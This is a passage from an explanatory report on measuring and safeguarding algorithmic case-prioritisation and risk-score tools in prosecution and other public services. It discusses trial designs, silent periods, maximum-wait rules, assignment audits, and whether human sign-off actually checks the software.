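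Something other than the recommendation may also change at the cut-off. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges already had risk levels when a policy of June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Both the recommendation and the risk label changed at the line between moderate and high risk, so Albright compared the gap in bail decisions at that line before and after the policy began. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for cases near that line. An office can use the same method if it saves several months of rankings from before the list goes live.

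### Randomising cases, offices or weeks

A randomised trial can measure effects across the whole ranking. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a child-protection score on 4,752 referrals in Northampton County in the United States. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Fewer children were reported again. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, staff barely changed how often they investigated high-scoring children, so an office can't assume its staff will respond to a score as staff elsewhere did.

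The effect can also differ between groups. In early data from the Dane County bail trial, Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women, and stricter for men rated as risky.

A list with limited places needs a particular kind of analysis. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (Boehmer, Nair and colleagues, 2024) studies a programme run by ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends recorded health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. Its health workers can telephone only some of the women each week, and they use a ranking to choose whom to call.

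Suppose a prosecutor's office randomly splits 800 files into two halves, and staff see a list of the top 50 for one half only. If listing a file makes it 10 percentage points more likely to be finished, the average across that half's 400 files rises by only 1.25 points, which is easy to miss. Boehmer and colleagues instead compare the 50 listed files with the 50 that the software would have listed in the other half. In their tests, this usually cut the margin of error by more than half.

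However, the method leaves out the other 350 files in each half, on the assumption that the list does not affect them. That is reasonable for telephone calls about health, but prosecutors may take time from unlisted cases to work on listed ones. The planned trial in Zacatecas has a related weakness, because the same staff handle the listed cases and the controls.

Randomising whole offices avoids most of this problem. Some offices get the list and others don't, and the researchers count every case in each. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial of this kind in 73 American schools with about 38,000 pupils. Roughly half the schools adopted an early warning system, and after a year they had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable change in suspensions or low grades.

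However, few places have 73 prosecutors' offices. With four offices, there are only six ways to choose the two that get the list, so the two best performers would both be list offices one time in six by chance alone. With ten offices, there are 252 ways to choose five, so a similar result is much less likely to occur by chance.

A single office could switch its list on and off in randomly chosen weeks. This works for quick outcomes, such as whether anyone opened a file. It works badly for results that take six months, because almost every case would span both kinds of week and staff would remember files from last week's list. Blocks of several months would help, but the office would need years to collect enough of them.

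### A silent period

In a silent period, the software ranks cases as usual but nobody sees the list, so the office can measure how often staff would have agreed with it anyway. Suppose staff work on 140 of the 300 cases the software lists during the silent period, and on 210 of 300 once they can see the list. The list seems to have changed about 70 choices, although someone who looked only at the later period would see 210 choices that appear to follow it.

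The office can test simpler rules at the same time by saving a list of the 300 oldest cases, or the 300 most serious, and comparing it with the software's choice. Perdomo and colleagues found that, under plausible assumptions about how much extra help benefits pupils, choosing pupils by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have worked as well as using individual risk scores. A prosecutor's office might similarly find that it doesn't need a complicated model.

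Before-and-after comparisons can mislead because other things change over time. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, reduced this problem by comparing defendants booked just before and just after a court adopted a risk score. Adopting the score increased release without money bail and reduced detention before trial. But a new chief prosecutor who arrived in the same month as the software would still distort such a comparison. Hiding the ranking during the silent period could also let cases expire, so the office should still send its warnings about cases that are about to expire.

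### Protecting cases low in the queue

Measurement can reveal a problem but does not get anyone's file opened. A maximum wait is the most direct remedy: a case that has waited long enough moves to the top, whatever its score. The trouble comes when more cases arrive than staff can handle. Suppose 60 cases arrive each week, staff have time for 50, and any case still waiting after 12 weeks goes first:

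| Weeks | Overdue cases handled each week | New cases handled each week | New cases left over each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 13–24 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 25–36 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 37–48 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 49–60 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 61–72 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

Under the rule, overdue cases take up all the staff's time after 60 weeks. Staff then handle cases in order of arrival rather than by rank, so an urgent new case has to wait three months.

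Requiring a decision when a file reaches the maximum wait would be safer than requiring a full investigation. Someone would read the overdue file, then either work on it or close it with reasons. At 15 minutes a file, ten overdue files a week would take two and a half hours. The victim would also have a decision to challenge, as long as the maximum wait ends well before the limitation period. None of the trials in Rome, Colorado or Dane County tested a maximum wait, so they can't show how often reading an overdue file would keep a good case from being missed.

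Reserving some capacity for randomly chosen files is a gentler option. An office with 400 files and time for 50 a week could give 45 places to the top of the list and draw the other five at random from the rest. A low-ranked file would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of being picked each week, or about 52 per cent over a year if it stayed open and the numbers stayed the same. Five higher-ranked files would lose their places each week. If attention would have raised their chance of finishing by 10 percentage points, and raises that of the random files by only 4, the office would finish about 16 fewer cases a year. But it would learn what its score misses, as Kent Police did by investigating a random sample of low-scoring assaults.

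Extra staff time would avoid that trade-off. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) finds that expanding screening capacity does more good than improving predictions, except when a system explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. The paper concerns programmes for the worst-off, such as support for unemployed people, so the result may not apply to prosecution. Still, an office about to buy a more accurate model should ask how many more files a paralegal could read for the same money.

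Publishing the criteria would let victims' groups and defence lawyers object to a bad rule before it affects thousands of cases. It wouldn't move any case up the queue, though, and it could help suspects work out which offences the office neglects. A reasonable compromise is to publish the factors, who chose them and how many cases go unread, but not the rank of any individual case.

### Checking who gets the cases

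Assigning cases by lottery among qualified people protects against steering, but some cases will be matched less well because the draw ignores who already knows the suspect's earlier cases. The lottery also makes it easier to study how much prosecutors differ.

An audit can check whether the draw is working. Suppose 200 fraud cases are drawn among four equally qualified prosecutors, so that each should get about 50. A fair draw would give a given prosecutor 70 or more in only about one in 1,000 audits, so a count of 70 would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one, such as a colleague's long illness.

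A count like this will not catch someone who rigs the assignment of a single case, so the office should also log every reassignment and repeated draw, including who ordered it and why. It should also compare hours worked with the weights the software uses, which requires staff to record their time. Many will resent that, and if they fill in the records hurriedly, the results could be worse than having no records.

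### Protecting an official's own judgement

Officials can resist a bad score more easily if they form a view before they see it. *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, by the consultancy CAI, reports that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receive a risk score only after making their own initial assessment. If an office records these first views, it can also count how often people change their minds after seeing the score.

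Reading a file before seeing the tool's score takes time that a triage list is meant to save. An office could do it for a random 20 files a week, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each. There is little evidence on how much this helps. The Colorado teams heard each allegation before they saw the score, but the trial did not vary the order, so the benefit may have come from something else.

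Forming a view before seeing the tool's output could also make people stubborn, and many overrides are bad. In an earlier version of their bail study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reported that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges chose their overrides no better than at random. A safeguard that only increases disagreement with the tool could therefore make decisions worse.

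Requiring reasons for accepting a recommendation, as well as for rejecting it, removes the incentive to accept just to save time. In the earlier example, a caseworker needed 70 minutes to reject ten of 40 recommendations, at four minutes each, and accept the rest at one minute each. If every acceptance also took four minutes because it needed a written reason, the work would take 160 minutes. Requiring reasons for only a random fifth of the acceptances, with nobody knowing in advance which ones, would reduce that to 88 minutes. Staff might still paste in the same sentence each time, so a supervisor would have to read some of the reasons.

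Another option is to show the score without a recommended action. Albright's results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation shifts some of the blame for a judge's mistakes to whoever designed it. But removing the recommendation may not remove all of the pressure to follow the tool. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) argues that people can treat a bare score as an implicit recommendation, as when a doctor takes a high risk score as advice to order a test.

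### Is a human signature enough?

The most common safeguard is to have a person approve the output. People seem to find this reassuring even when the reviewer does very little. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated how fair they found decisions on bail, sentences and arbitration. In some cases a person decided alone, in others an algorithm did, and in others a person reviewed what the algorithm had recommended. Participants rated the algorithm alone as less fair than the human alone, but adding a human reviewer closed the gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

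Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Their experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed, not whether the reviewer caught any mistakes. A lack of complaints about a tool with human sign-off is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking it. The evidence is even weaker for a triage list, because people whose files are not opened may not know they have anything to complain about.

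A better test is whether reviewers notice when the software is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2022) studied child-protection call screeners who had been shown incorrect risk scores because of a glitch. After the tool was introduced, screeners' decisions moved closer to its assessments, but screeners were less likely to follow the incorrect scores, so human review can evidently correct some errors.

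An office could run this test on purpose by mixing a few closed cases with known results into the week's files, giving some of them badly wrong scores, and counting how many of those errors reviewers catch. No live case would suffer, but staff would lose some time and might feel tricked unless the office told them in advance that such tests happen. The office should also check whether reviewers opened each file before signing. Neither check covers files below the cut-off, because no one reviews them.

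### The current American guidance

*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, which the Council on Criminal Justice's AI task force published in March 2026, is the most detailed recent guidance for American agencies. It is not law, and agencies can adapt it. It classifies tools as low or substantial risk, and deliberately sets a low threshold for substantial risk, at around 4 on a scale of 1 to 10.

A tool is likely to be a substantial risk if it influences decisions such as arrest, charging or sentencing, or if it processes sensitive personal data. Most lists of criminal cases would meet at least one of these tests. Even scheduling software could be a substantial risk if it affects procedural rights. Warren and colleagues' taxonomy, written for the same Council two months later, is less strict and rates case prioritisation as a moderate risk, although it rates only the risk to equity.

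For every AI tool, the Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to present outputs as recommendations, show the information behind them, train staff about automation bias and run a pilot against current practice. Staff should record each override with a reason, and the agency should regularly publish how often overrides happen and why. A substantial-risk tool also needs:

- a pilot of at least six months
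- written approval from the head of the agency or a designated official
- validation by experts who work for neither the agency nor the vendor
- a formal comparison with approaches that do not use AI
- a way for people to learn how AI affected their case and to challenge the decision
- a full reassessment every year

The Council's advice that agencies "compare to alternatives, not to nothing" is particularly useful. An office that followed it would have to ask whether its model works better than a list of the oldest cases.

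The rule on overrides is weaker because staff must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, which gives busy staff a reason to accept. Substantial-risk tools need complete logs of their use, so an auditor could count acceptances but might not learn why staff agreed. Published override rates are also hard to interpret, and they leave out files that nobody opened.

A six-month pilot could run the tool for two months without showing staff its list, then show them the list for four. Comparing the two periods could show whether staff open different files when they see the list. Six months is too short to follow most of those files to a verdict or to the end of a limitation period. The agency could check those outcomes at the yearly reassessment, but only if it keeps the pilot's rankings, including those of cases the tool never listed.
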